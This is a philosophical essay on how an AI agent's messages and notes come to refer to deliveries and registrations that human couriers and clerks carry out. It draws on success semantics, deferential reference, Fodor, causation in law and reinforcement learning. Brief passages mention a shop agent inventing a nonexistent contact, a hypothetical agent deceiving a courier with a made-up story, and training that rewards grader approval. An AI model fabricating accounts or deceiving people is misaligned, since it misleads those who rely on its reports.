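# How an AI agent can refer to outcomes that other people bring about for it

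## Acting through other people, and why it raises a question about reference

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It is usually built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. The software around the model lets it take in new information, keep notes and use tools such as e-mail. Most agents have no body. When a task requires getting a parcel to another building or making an entry in a public register, the agent writes to a person, who carries out that step.

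Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing, or kind of thing, it is about. Philosophers have long asked what makes this relation hold for human speakers. Two of their ideas, success semantics and deferential reference, give very different roles to a person the speaker relies on to get something done.

An agent looks after the affairs of a woman who has just moved house. It writes to a courier, asking him to take a parcel from the depot to flat 12, and to a clerk at the town hall, asking her to register the change of address. If all goes well, the courier and the clerk will have done both by evening, and the agent will only have sent two short messages. What makes those messages, and the notes and plans behind them, refer to that parcel and that registration?

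People already do this kind of work for agents. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, lists collecting a package as a sample job and claims to have more than 787,000 profiles. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, since superseded, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, but it had to ask staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, to fill the fridge. Its e-mail tool sent no real e-mail, but real people came to restock the shop. A year later Andon Labs had an agent called Luna running a store in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, with Andon Labs as their formal employer.

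### Three kinds of intermediary

An intermediary is a person whose own action links an agent's message to the outcome the agent intended. Intermediaries differ in how much they contribute to that outcome.

The courier carries out a physical task. The agent wants a state of the world in which the parcel is in flat 12, and a neighbour or a delivery robot could also bring it about. The courier can dawdle, get lost or refuse, but the agent can specify its aim without referring to him.

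Suppose the agent also writes to the woman herself that the boiler in her new flat is old and that she should have it repaired. The message gives her a reason to act, but whether she does depends on how she weighs that reason. She may look at the price and leave the boiler as it is.

Unlike the courier's walk, which causes the delivery, the clerk's entry is itself the official outcome, the registration. Only someone with the clerk's authority can register an address. If the woman slipped into the office and typed her address into the right field, the entry would be a forgery.

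Real cases mix these kinds. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) describes how the agent Luna dealt with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Despite the headline, Luna only issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Like the woman with the boiler, they were free to reject the advice, and their act ended the employment, just as the clerk's entry registers the address.

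### From a chicken to a theory of content

An agent can use a word fluently even if the word refers to nothing. During the 2025 trial, the shopkeeping agent invented a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Anthropic reported that no such person existed. The agent's messages about Sarah were grammatical, but they referred to nobody. Something beyond the words has to connect them to the world, and one proposal is that successful action makes that connection.

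The proposal goes back to Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927), in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with that sort. We may say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, meaning only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey held that the belief is about poison, rather than stripes or size, because avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal. In general, a set of actions that is useful exactly when some condition *p* holds may count as a belief that *p*, even if the animal has no words for it, and the belief is true when *p* holds.

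Ramsey then turned to beliefs that people express in words, which he preferred to discuss. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, treats this as an explicit limit on the chicken idea, but in the 1927 text Ramsey only sets the chicken's kind of belief aside as not his topic. Either way, the point matters for AI agents because they typically keep their notes and plans as written sentences. To cover those, we need the bolder version that J. T. Whyte published in 1990 and meant for all beliefs.

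Whyte's formula is that the truth condition of a belief *B* is the condition *p* such that, for every desire *D*, if *p* holds, the action that *B* and *D* would together cause fulfils *D*. (Read strictly, this makes *p* only a sufficient condition, so "she lives in flat 12 and it is Tuesday" would also qualify as the truth condition of the belief that she lives in flat 12. Ramsey's "if, and only if" rules that out by making the condition necessary too.) Theories that follow this pattern are called success semantics. They hold that the success conditions of the actions based on a belief determine the belief's content. An action's success condition is the state of the world that must hold for the action to achieve its aim.

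The words "any desire" matter because the same belief can serve many goals. Suppose the agent has a state that we would describe as the belief that the woman lives in flat 12. If its goal is to get her parcel to her, this state leads it to write "flat 12" to the courier. If the goal is that her insurer can reach her, the agent gives the insurer the same address, and if the goal is that the decorators leave her in peace, it tells them to start on another floor. These actions and their results have little in common, but each action works, other things being in order, if she does live in flat 12. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, insist on distinguishing the truth condition, which is what stays the same in the world across all the goals, from the result of any one action, such as the arrival of the parcel. They also restrict the principle to full beliefs, those that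 a believer simply takes to be true, because a half-belief that it will rain cannot guarantee a dry picnic.

A single action usually rests on several beliefs. The message to the courier also depends on the agent's belief that the parcel is at the depot, so its success alone cannot show the content of each belief. Defenders reply that one has to look across many actions. Nanay compares the method to solving simultaneous equations, where a belief's content is what it contributes to the success of different actions when combined with different sets of true beliefs. The philosopher D. H. Mellor gave an example that Rumfitt retells and criticises in *Tempered Pragmatism* (2016). A man walks to the pub for a cider because he believes that it is open and that it has cider. On a day when he wants beer, the belief that the pub is open still helps lead him there, but the belief about cider does not.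 The two beliefs therefore differ in content, although together they produced the first walk. Critics object that even a full set of true beliefs does not guarantee success if, for example, the cupboard door turns out to be locked.

So far this covers beliefs, but the parcel's being in flat 12 is a goal of the agent's, and goals need their own account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote one from Robert Stalnaker, on which wanting an outcome is being disposed to do whatever would be likely to produce it if one's beliefs were true. Combined with Whyte's formula, this explains beliefs in terms of desires and desires in terms of beliefs, so the theory seems to need an independent way to determine what counts as success. For language models, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) looks for this in the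 training processes that made the model's dispositions stable.

### Deferential reference

Someone who cannot tell a viola from a violin can still order a viola, and can rightly complain if a violin arrives. Her word "viola" refers to violas because she uses it as players and instrument makers do, and they can tell what it applies to. This is deferential reference, in which a speaker relies on other people's use of a word to refer to something she could not identify alone. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made the underlying idea famous with thought experiments in the 1970s. They had human speakers in mind, and whether a program can defer to anyone is a further question. If it can, the agent is in much the same position as the viola buyer. It has never seen flat 12, could not tell it from flat 11 by looking, and may know little about what the town hall does with a change of address. Its words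 would still refer to the flat that residents and postmen call flat 12 and to whatever clerks call registering.

### Where the two ideas pull apart

On both accounts the agent depends on other people, but for different things. In success semantics, the agent's action succeeds only if the intermediary does his part. In deferential reference, other people matter because they know what the words apply to, and they would know this even if no courier ever set out. One lost parcel changes nothing on either view, since Whyte's formula concerns what would guarantee success, not what happened on one occasion. Distinguishing the two accounts requires a case in which success and common usage would give the agent's words different referents.

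Suppose the landlord renumbered the doors last year, and the old flat 12, where the woman lives, is now flat 14. The agent has an out-of-date document on file and believes she lives in flat 12. The courier learned the building years ago and still takes anything for flat 12 to the old door, so the parcel reaches her. If we go by success, the agent's belief looks true, since its messages to this courier work because she lives behind the old door. If the agent defers to the landlord's numbering, the belief is false and the parcel reached her by luck.

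The problem for success semantics gets worse if there is a second courier who goes by the new numbers. The same belief then leads to two messages, and they cannot both work, whichever door she lives behind. The two accounts would agree again if the agent deferred to whichever courier it is writing to, but that needs a reason to prefer the courier's usage to the landlord's, and his holding the parcel does not seem to be one.

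In the courier example, the agent can depend on different people for the outcome and for the meaning of its request. The courier moves the parcel, and others settle which flat is flat 12. The clerk may fill both roles. Her act is the registration, and she is also one of the few people who can tell what counts as one. An agent with a hazy idea of registration depends on her for the outcome and, if it defers to her, for the meaning of its own request.

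If an agent's reference comes from its success, one could hold that this success includes the outcome a person brings about for it, much as it would include an outcome brought about with a tool. Or one could hold that the person's decision breaks the link between the agent and the outcome, so the agent succeeds only in getting its message received. One could also deny that reference comes from success, and say instead that the agent borrows its reference from a language community, or that the content belongs to the exchange between agent and person rather than to either alone.

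### What the question takes for granted

All of this assumes that agents have states that work like beliefs and goals. The agent stores such a state and combines it with others to decide what to do next, and the resulting behaviour suits the world if the state is right. This assumption is only about what the states do, so it doesn't settle whether the agent has subjective experience.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the assumption. They review the leading theories of belief and desire and find that almost all of them allow language agents to have both. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plan. They argue that, without the goal, little would unify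 these conversations. This agent also acted through others, because the party needed guests, but those guests were programs too.

The defence does not answer the question about reference. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's belief that *P* is a sentence in its memory with *P* as its content. This assumes that the sentence has that content, but the examples of the courier and the clerk make it unclear how the agent's sentences get their content.

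Other theories, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report and reject, tie belief or desire to conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so a system without experience is at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If that theory is right and AI agents feel nothing, they have no desires, and a formula about the fulfilment of desires does not apply to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that, on most theories, neither belief nor desire requires consciousness, and that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

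There is also a milder doubt about which beliefs and goals to attribute to a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we usually infer what a creature believes from what it does and what it wants, and that what language models want is uncertain too. The inference is harder for a model that only converses, because its utterances are its only actions. It is slightly easier for an agent that writes to couriers, because although the agent still acts through utterances, we can also see whether a parcel arrives.

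Even then, the step from belief to action may be unreliable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments in small text-based grid worlds, in which researchers estimated what agents believed from the agents' reports and their internal activity. Some failures seemed to come from how the agents acted on the information they had, not from missing information. Whyte's formula identifies a belief by the actions it would cause. The less reliably an agent's beliefs lead to those actions, the less anyone can infer about its beliefs from its successes and failures.

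## The view that success reaches the outcome through the person

The parcel may pass through a sorting machine, a van and a lift before the courier carries it the last few metres to flat 12. Nobody thinks the van makes it harder for the agent's message to be about flat 12. The simplest answer to the question of reference treats the courier the same way, as one more part of the mechanism that turns messages into outcomes, so that the agent's success reaches through him to the flat.

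The best argument for treating a person this way comes from a case in which the person supplies information. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), the philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed people who, like himself, cannot tell an elm from a beech by looking. He thought the usual claim that they defer to experts was as "loopy" as saying that someone with litmus paper defers to the paper, or that someone who looks up the day of the week defers to the calendar. He argued that he can tell elms from beeches because he can ask a botanist, just as he can tell acids from bases because he can use litmus. In both cases, he sets up a situation in which the botanist's answer, or the colour of the paper, reliably depends on what the tree or the sample is. Then he only has to hear what the botanist calls the tree, or see whether the paper turns red. *How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis 1998) quotes the passage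 at length.

Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain why such cases mattered to Fodor. He wanted to hold both that thinking is computation, which responds only to the form of symbols, and that a symbol's content is its causal or lawful relation to things in the world. These views are hard to combine for a person who cannot tell elms from beeches, because her symbols for the two trees may play the same part in her computations and still differ in content. If she can tell the trees apart by asking someone, though, the difference is accessible to her.

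### How a person can sustain a link to the world

Fodor's theory of content starts from the idea that an event carries information about its reliable cause, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. To a first approximation, the concept of a cat is about cats because cats reliably bring it to mind. But a crumpled bag on a dark night can reliably bring it to mind too, and the concept isn't about bags. Fodor's solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, was that bags bring the concept to mind only because cats do. If cats didn't bring it to mind, bags wouldn't either, but cats still would if bags didn't.

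Something has to sustain such a link. No sense organ detects protons, but a physicist who knows enough theory can infer from her instruments that a proton is present. Fodor held that her theory sustains the link between protons and her concept of a proton but is not part of the concept, and that how the link is sustained does not matter for the concept's content.

Margolis describes several kinds of "sustaining mechanism". One is a scientific theory. Another is knowledge of how things of a kind look and move, together with the belief that some hidden property makes them what they are. The kind that matters for couriers and clerks is the "deference-based sustaining mechanism", which draws on Hilary Putnam's work on language. Here a person needs only a little information, such as that the trees are called "elms" in English, and a disposition to rely on people who can tell which trees those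 are. This reliance can be indirect, as when a child relies on her parents, who may know nothing about elms but know how to find someone who does.

A mechanism in this sense can therefore contain people. Brook and Stainton report another example from Fodor that makes the same point. Looking like a dollar bill and being one go together very reliably, because the police stamp out counterfeiting. Police officers decide whom to pursue, and Fodor still counted their work as a mechanism. (Brook and Stainton complain that for two of the puzzles he discusses he never names a comparable mechanism, but they leave the expert cases aside.)

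### Turning the argument round

In Fodor's argument, the world affects the thinker through the botanist. With a courier the direction is reversed, because the agent affects the world through the courier. Fodor didn't discuss couriers, so anyone who applies his argument to them has to check that each step still works in that direction.

Fodor cannot identify the tree by looking, so he makes the botanist's answer depend on the tree. The agent has no body and cannot carry the parcel, so it makes the parcel's destination depend on its message. If it had written "flat 9", the parcel would have gone to flat 9. With a good courier, this dependence can be as reliable as a botanist's judgement.

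Fodor then replaces a hard problem with an easier one, and the agent does the same. Instead of moving a parcel across town, the agent only has to write the right number. This step still works after the reversal.

The argument is most likely to fail in the step from litmus paper to people, because a courier can decide whether to set out. But the botanist makes decisions too, and may refuse to answer or deliberately call a beech an elm. If this possibility does not stop Fodor from telling elms from beeches, then the courier's freedom does not by itself stop the agent from getting parcels delivered. Someone who thinks it does must explain why a person's decision matters more when acting through them than when learning from them.

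This shows that the agent has an ability, but not yet what the agent's words are about. Fodor's theory does not help with that, because it makes a concept's content depend on what causes the concept, and the courier acts only after the agent has formed its belief and written its message. Even if there were no couriers, the tenancy agreement and the woman's e-mails would still cause the agent to think of flat 12.

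Reversing the theory as well, so that a state is about the effect on which its other effects depend, handles only some mistakes. It works for a courier who mistakes the door of flat 11 for that of flat 12, because he ends up at the wrong door only because "flat 12" normally sends couriers to flat 12. It fails for a courier who misreads 12 as 21. He would still go to flat 21 even if "12" meant nothing to couriers, since his mistake relies on "21" sending couriers to flat 21. Neither the link from "12" to flat 12 nor the link from "12" to flat 21 depends on the other, so the reversed rule cannot choose between the two flats. The courier's defender needs a theory that ties content to results in some other way, and success semantics is the obvious candidate.

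### Whose delivery is it?

If content depends on the success of the agent's actions, it matters whether the parcel's arrival is part of the agent's action. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we stretch descriptions of what someone did to include the results. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) retells Feinberg's example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter startled Paul and thereby caused his death, or that Peter killed him.

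Donald Davidson stated the principle more broadly: "an agent causes what his actions cause". By that standard, a person who has a letter delivered has, in one sense, delivered it. If sending a message is one of the AI agent's actions, the agent has also caused the parcel to arrive.

Feinberg's own version is stricter. It requires a specific verb for bringing about the result, as "kill" is for causing a death, and such a verb often doesn't fit when one person gets another to act. For example, if you make someone move his finger, you haven't moved his finger. Davidson noticed the same problem: if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones certainly has not shot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that he killed him. Ludwig (2017) explains in *Proxy Agency* that many verbs apply only if a person brings something about without anyone else's action in between. You cannot butter your bread by having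 someone else butter it, because although you are a cause of the buttering, the other person's action comes in between.

Fockner argues that Feinberg and Davidson do not really disagree. Davidson started from an action and added its effects, while Feinberg started from ordinary sentences about actions and looked for causes hidden in their verbs. The sentence "Peter caused Paul's death" has no cause hidden in its verb, so Feinberg had nothing to extract. If Fockner is right, the demand for a special verb comes from how Feinberg analysed sentences and does not limit what an agent can bring about.

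In any case, the verb hardly matters for success semantics. Whyte's formula concerns whether the agent's desire is fulfilled, and the agent wanted the parcel to be in flat 12. It did not want to carry the parcel there itself. (A child who insists on buttering her own bread does want to do it herself, so a parent who butters it for her frustrates that desire.) Likewise, if the woman takes the agent's advice and calls a plumber, nobody would say that the agent repaired the boiler, but the boiler works, as the agent wanted.

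The accordion effect can show that an outcome is among the effects of an agent's action, but not that the agent's words refer to that outcome. In Davidson's example, a man flicks a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Similarly, an AI agent that sends a message to have a parcel taken up to flat 12 may also wake a neighbour's dog. Waking the dog is as much an effect of the message as the delivery is, but the message was not about the dog.

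### Acting through a proxy

Sometimes we go further and count another person's act as our own. Ludwig calls this proxy agency. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy, and when its spokesperson reads out a statement, the company makes an announcement. Proxies can have a good deal of freedom. If an investor gives someone power of attorney over her savings, she buys and sells shares through him, although she does not intentionally buy the particular shares he picks.

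Purchases by proxy lend some support to the view that success can pass through a person. When a woman buys something through a proxy, he weighs the options and decides for himself, but the purchase is still hers. So a result can still be attributed to the person who started the process, even when it depends on someone else's free decision.

But proxies are not much like vans or motors. Ludwig holds that a proxy can act for someone only if that person has authorised him, directly or through others, and the other parties to the transaction accept the arrangement. A child's court-appointed guardian is therefore not the child's proxy, and when the guardian sells the child's property, we do not say that the child sells it. A van needs no authority to carry a parcel, and neither does the courier, who gets it to flat 12 whether or not anyone regards him as acting for the agent. The clerk does need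 authority, but she gets it from the town, so she isn't the agent's proxy either.

The most likely proxy in the story is the AI agent itself, which acts for the woman who asked it to report her move. In Ludwig's account, though, proxies accept their roles, and whether a program can do that is an open question. If it can, the agent might pass its authority on, since Ludwig allows proxies to appoint further proxies. For example, it could ask a neighbour to sign for the parcel in the woman's name, and his signature would count as hers.

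Proxy agency therefore supports the view only in part. It shows that other people's decisions need not prevent one's success, but in these cases the reason is an agreement among people, and a motor involves no such agreement.

### What the behaviour was for

One way to choose among an action's many effects is to ask which of them explains why the agent came to act this way. David Papineau and Nicholas Shea have both built theories of content on this idea. Their theories rely on a selection history, meaning the evolution, learning or training through which a state survived because it helped to produce success.

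For Papineau, a desire's content is the result it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it produce such results. This avoids the circularity between beliefs and desires in Whyte's formula, because a desire's history determines what counts as success. Papineau's account also differs from Fodor's. Brook and Stainton note that Fodor wanted content to be tied to computation by something operating in the present, so he gave evolution no role in it. A defender of the courier can keep Fodor's comparison of people with instruments but has to drop this restriction.

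Shea starts from behaviour that cognitive scientists want to explain, such as a rat finding its way back to food in a maze. Reaching an outcome counts as a success if the rat can do it in varied circumstances and if a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. The content of the rat's internal state is the condition that helps to explain how it succeeds. Whether the state represents the food's location correctly explains why the rat reaches the food or fails to.

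Shea designed his account for fairly simple states. He set aside states whose content depends on giving reasons to other people or on having the structure of a sentence, and an AI agent's written notes may well be among them. Applying his account to "flat 12" therefore extends it beyond the cases he meant it for.

Suppose that for some months the agent has kept a note that the woman lives in flat 12, and that it has learned to use such notes because doing so gets parcels to people. Her parcels arrive even when things go wrong, because the agent writes to another courier if one is ill and tries again the next day if the depot is shut. The parcels would still arrive if a colleague or a delivery robot replaced the courier, but they would stop reaching her if she moved to flat 30 and the note stayed the same.

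So messages based on this note succeed because she lives in flat 12. Somebody or something has to carry each parcel, but a reliable courier goes to whichever door is given in the message, so the courier doesn't explain why "12" works and "30" would not. On the functional view, the agent's state is about the flat where she lives. It need not be about the courier, just as the rat's state need not be about its own legs.

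### How training could reach past the courier

All this requires the agent to have learned from what happened to the parcels. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) shows how some machines could learn in this way and why others could not.

Butlin contrasts supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system receives the correct output for each training example. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned this way to sort images into 1,000 categories, and its answer to one image did not affect which image came next. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It can therefore learn actions that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible. Butlin argues that this kind of training gives a system goals, and that AlexNet's did not.

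One of his examples is a system that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning. For each action *a* in a situation *s*, such a system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After acting, it moves the estimate some way in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

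Suppose a program learns to send parcels this way. It writes to the courier, waits while he walks, and gets a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives. Let γ be 0.9, each estimate start at 0, and each update correct half of the error. After the first delivery, the estimate for waiting rises to 0.5, but the estimate for writing the message stays at 0 because writing brought no immediate reward. On the second delivery, the error for writing is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so that estimate rises to 0.225. The estimate for writing has risen because the courier later delivered the parcel, even though the program has never seen the place where he delivered it.

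The formula has no separate term for the courier. He affects the calculation only by changing how likely some situations are to follow the message, as a van or a motor would. So in this kind of learning, the person is one more link in the mechanism.

It is less clear how far this applies to agents built on language models. These models first learn to predict text from examples that supply the right continuation, which is closer to AlexNet's training than to the Atari player's. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, but the reward may depend on whether a grader likes the message rather than on whether any parcel arrives. In that case, the behaviour's function would be to win the grader's approval. So whether an agent's success reaches flat 12 depends partly on what its developers chose to reward.

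Selection history also matters for the renumbered building, where one courier takes parcels for flat 12 to the old door and another uses the new numbers. If the agent learned to use addresses in many buildings where couriers follow the current numbers, then "flat 12" plausibly refers to the flat that now has that number, and the agent's belief about where the woman lives is false. But suppose the agent has kept this particular note because the first courier's deliveries always reached her. The note's history then supports taking "flat 12" to refer to the flat that used to have that number. The agent has both histories, and it isn't obvious which should determine what "flat 12" refers to.

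### An agent that does not intend to learn

Fodor wrote that he consults the litmus and the botanist "with malice aforethought", intending their responses to give him true beliefs. An AI agent may have no such intention when it asks a question or sends a request. A critic could say that the comparison then fails, because without the intention the agent would merely be producing text that deliveries happen to follow, just as Fodor would merely be standing near someone who talks about trees.

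But Fodor's theory of content does not require the intention. The intention helps explain why consulting a botanist is a way for Fodor to tell elms from beeches, since he does it on purpose. His concept's content depends on its link to elms, regardless of what sustains that link. Margolis requires only a disposition to rely on the right people, which a small child can have without planning to learn about trees.

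An intention also couldn't be the original source of reference. Someone who intends to find out whether a liquid is an acid already has a thought about acids, and an agent that intends a parcel to reach flat 12 already refers to flat 12. Explaining the agent's reference by that intention would be circular.

Using a courier is different from merely causing him to make a trip. If a book falls on a keyboard and happens to send him to flat 12, the book hasn't succeeded at anything. On the functional account, the difference is that the agent learned to send couriers because doing so got parcels delivered, while the book's fall has no such history.

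The accordion effect requires more than that, because Davidson applied it only where someone acts intentionally under some description. An officer who presses a button to order tea but fires a torpedo has sunk the ship it hits, though he wouldn't have if a wave had thrown him against the button. So the AI agent must at least send its message intentionally for the delivery to count as something it did.

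Some artificial systems may meet this condition. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. An agent that works out that the courier can reach flat 12 by evening, and writes to him because of that, seems a good candidate, provided that the reasoning guides what it does. An agent that has only learned to write plausible messages does not qualify on these grounds. Its words may still refer to the flat, but something other than its success would have to explain how.

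## The view that a person's decision breaks the chain

Some people think an agent can't itself achieve an outcome that depends on another person's decision. If the agent asks a courier to make a delivery, he can understand the message and decide to go home instead, whereas a van can break down but can't decide to. On this view, the agent succeeds in getting its message to the courier, but the delivery is his own doing. If reference depends on success, the agent's words could refer to the courier getting the message but not to the delivery.

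### Free acts in the law

Courts need a way to limit how far responsibility extends. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered one in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959), which starts from how people ordinarily talk about causes. A fire needs oxygen, but people usually blame the short circuit or the dropped cigarette. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles behind such examples, that people single out abnormal conditions and that they single out free human acts. What counts as abnormal depends on the setting, so oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that normally keeps it out.

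A free act can also displace an earlier cause. Hart and Honoré write that "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" ends the earlier causal connection if that person meant to exploit the situation. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, illustrate this with a forest fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, it is only part of the circumstances, and whoever lit the fire still caused the damage. But if a stranger pours petrol on a fire that would not otherwise have burned the forest, the stranger caused the damage.

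As Summers stresses, the second person's act can break the chain even if it was natural and probable. This counts against the comparison between couriers and litmus paper, which relied on the courier being dependable. Even a predictable courier walks to flat 12 freely and knows what he is doing. On this view, the delivery would be a consequence of his decision and no longer of the agent's message.

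The metaphor of a broken chain can mislead, though, because these breaks are not physical gaps in the course of events, as Honoré later explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). A more recent encyclopedia entry with the same title gives the example of a man who survives a stabbing but drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. The stabbing contributed to his death by putting him in the ambulance, but a court would probably not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. The stabbing is still causally linked to the drowning, as the agent's message is to the parcel, and both links would satisfy a theory of reference that requires only a causal link.

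Hart and Honoré also made an exception that covers most messages to couriers and clerks. A fully voluntary act need not break the chain if one person induced another to do it by giving him a reason, for example through advice, persuasion or a bribe. Hart and Honoré discussed these "interpersonal transactions" separately from their central notion of a cause. The stranger with the petrol acts for his own reasons, but the courier goes to flat 12 because the agent asked him to. The clerk registers the address because the agent notified her of it and her job requires her to deal with such notices. If the woman has her boiler repaired on the agent's advice, her decision is a clear example of the exception.

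The principle does apply to someone who merely finds an opportunity in the message. Suppose a thief reads that the parcel is at the depot and takes it. The theft is his, and nobody would say that the message was about it. (Even here Hart and Honoré allowed some exceptions, for opportunities that people are known to exploit often, such as an unlocked car in an area with many thefts.)

The exception for reasons weakens the legal argument but does not prove that the agent caused the delivery. Honoré thought that we would naturally say someone caused another person's act if he coerced or deceived her, but not if he only advised her, although the relation is similar. He also noted that people often act for several reasons. The woman may call the plumber because of the agent's message, a cold bathroom and a neighbour's complaints about his own old boiler. Even if we know that these together were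 enough to persuade her, we may not know whether she would have called without the message.

The legal distinctions also give an odd result if we use them to explain reference. In criminal law, someone who deceives another person into doing damage may be directly responsible for it, as if he had used a machine. By that standard, an agent that sent the courier to flat 12 with a made-up story would have a firmer link to the delivery than an agent that asked him honestly. It would be strange if the lie therefore referred to flat 12 more securely, since the courier has to understand the words "flat 12" in both cases. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible for an outcome, but it seems to have little to do with what a message refers to.

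One of Honoré's reasons for limiting responsibility also applies to good outcomes. A student who passes an exam usually owes something to parents, teachers and whoever paid the fees. If we attributed the success to all of them equally, it would no longer be specially the student's. That seems right about credit, but success semantics concerns only whether a desire was fulfilled, and the teacher's desire for the student to pass was fulfilled.

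### When someone else moves your arm

Philosophers of action have discussed a stranger kind of case, in which a second person intervenes between someone's intention and the movement of his body. Christopher Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), imagined a neurophysiologist who can tell from a man's brain what he intends to do and decides to produce exactly the movement the intention calls for. The man intends to raise his arm, and the scientist makes it go up. If he had intended to point at the door, the scientist would have made the arm do that instead.

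The movement depends very closely on the man's intention, but Peacocke concluded that the man does not raise his arm intentionally, because the connection passes through the scientist's own intention. If this is true of an arm, it might also be true of a parcel that moves only because a courier has decided to carry it.

John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), thought it too strict to rule out every connection that passes through a second agent, because another person might restore a link that an injury had cut, much as an artificial device could. He therefore looked at who controls the movement while it is happening. For the movement to be a person's own action, any feedback needed to keep it on course must, if it goes to anyone, go to that person. So if a scientist watches a man's arm rise and keeps correcting it, the man is not the one raising it, but he may be if she only passes his signals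 on to the arm.

Both verdicts are about what it takes to move one's own body. For an AI agent without a body, the closest equivalent is sending a message. Normally no other person's intention comes between the agent's decision to send a message and the sending, though one does if a member of staff has to approve every e-mail. What happens after that is more like the later results of a human action. A ship's captain can turn the ship intentionally by giving an order, although the helmsman has to decide to obey it. If Peacocke's restriction also applied to all later results, hardly anyone in charge of other people would achieve much intentionally.

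Part of Bishop's idea does apply here. On the way to flat 12, the courier checks the door numbers and takes the stairs if the lift is out of order, so he controls the walk, and the agent doesn't. The agent may still have some control over whether the parcel arrives, because it can send another courier if it learns that the first has failed. How much of the delivery is the agent's doing then depends on how closely it follows events. If it sends a message and never checks what happened, it has very little control.

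Even if Peacocke is entirely right that the man does not raise his arm intentionally, the question of reference remains open. The man still intends to raise his arm, and the scientist can choose the right movement only because that intention is already about raising it.

An opponent could reply that the man's intention got its content during the years when he moved his arm without help, while the agent has never carried a parcel anywhere. But we can imagine a woman who has no such history either, because her every movement since birth has gone through the scientist. Peacocke's and Bishop's conditions specify when a movement is someone's action, but they don't determine what her intentions are about. One could suspect that her intentions have only ever been about getting the scientist to do something.

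### Whether the content stops at the clerk

The same suspicion applies to the agent. Suppose it has written to the clerk fifty times on behalf of different people, and has got what it wanted whenever she complied. Its goal may be only that she comply, and we may be reading the registration into that goal because we know how town halls work.

Complying with a message means doing what its sender requests, so if the agent requests a registration, the clerk's compliance already includes the registration. Someone who wants the content to stop short of the registration therefore has to describe the clerk's behaviour without relying on what the message means. They might say that the agent's goal is for her to type an address into a certain field.

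This is a real alternative, because the clerk can type an address without registering it, and an address can be registered without being typed. She might type it into a practice copy of the register by mistake, or the town might go back to paper forms. But when she types it into the official register, her typing is the registration, so there is no further event that the content could fail to refer to. The courier's leaving the parcel and the woman's receiving it are separate events. He can leave it outside flat 12, exactly as the agent asked, and a thief can take it before she comes home.

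Changing the route helps to decide between the nearer and the farther content, because it shows which result the agent keeps pursuing. If the agent finds out that the clerk used the practice copy and writes to her again, her typing was only a means. If the town opens an online form that needs no clerk and the agent switches to it, that is further evidence that its goal was the registration. An agent that keeps writing to her after the address is registered seems to care about her typing, as does one that would cross off the task even if it knew she had used the practice copy. Two agents could behave alike for years and differ only once the route changes. Whyte's formula allows for this, since it covers the actions a belief would cause as well as those it has caused.

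Nanay proposes a rule that might seem to favour the nearer content. His theory is about the states that directly guide an action, such as the one that guides your hand towards an apple. If this state is correct, you are more likely to succeed in reaching for the apple and in grasping it, whatever your other mental states. Its being correct makes you more likely to lift the apple only if you also have the right idea of how to lift apples. Nanay picks the most inclusive action that the state helps with regardless of your other states, which here is grasping. The state's content is then whatever makes grasping more likely to succeed.

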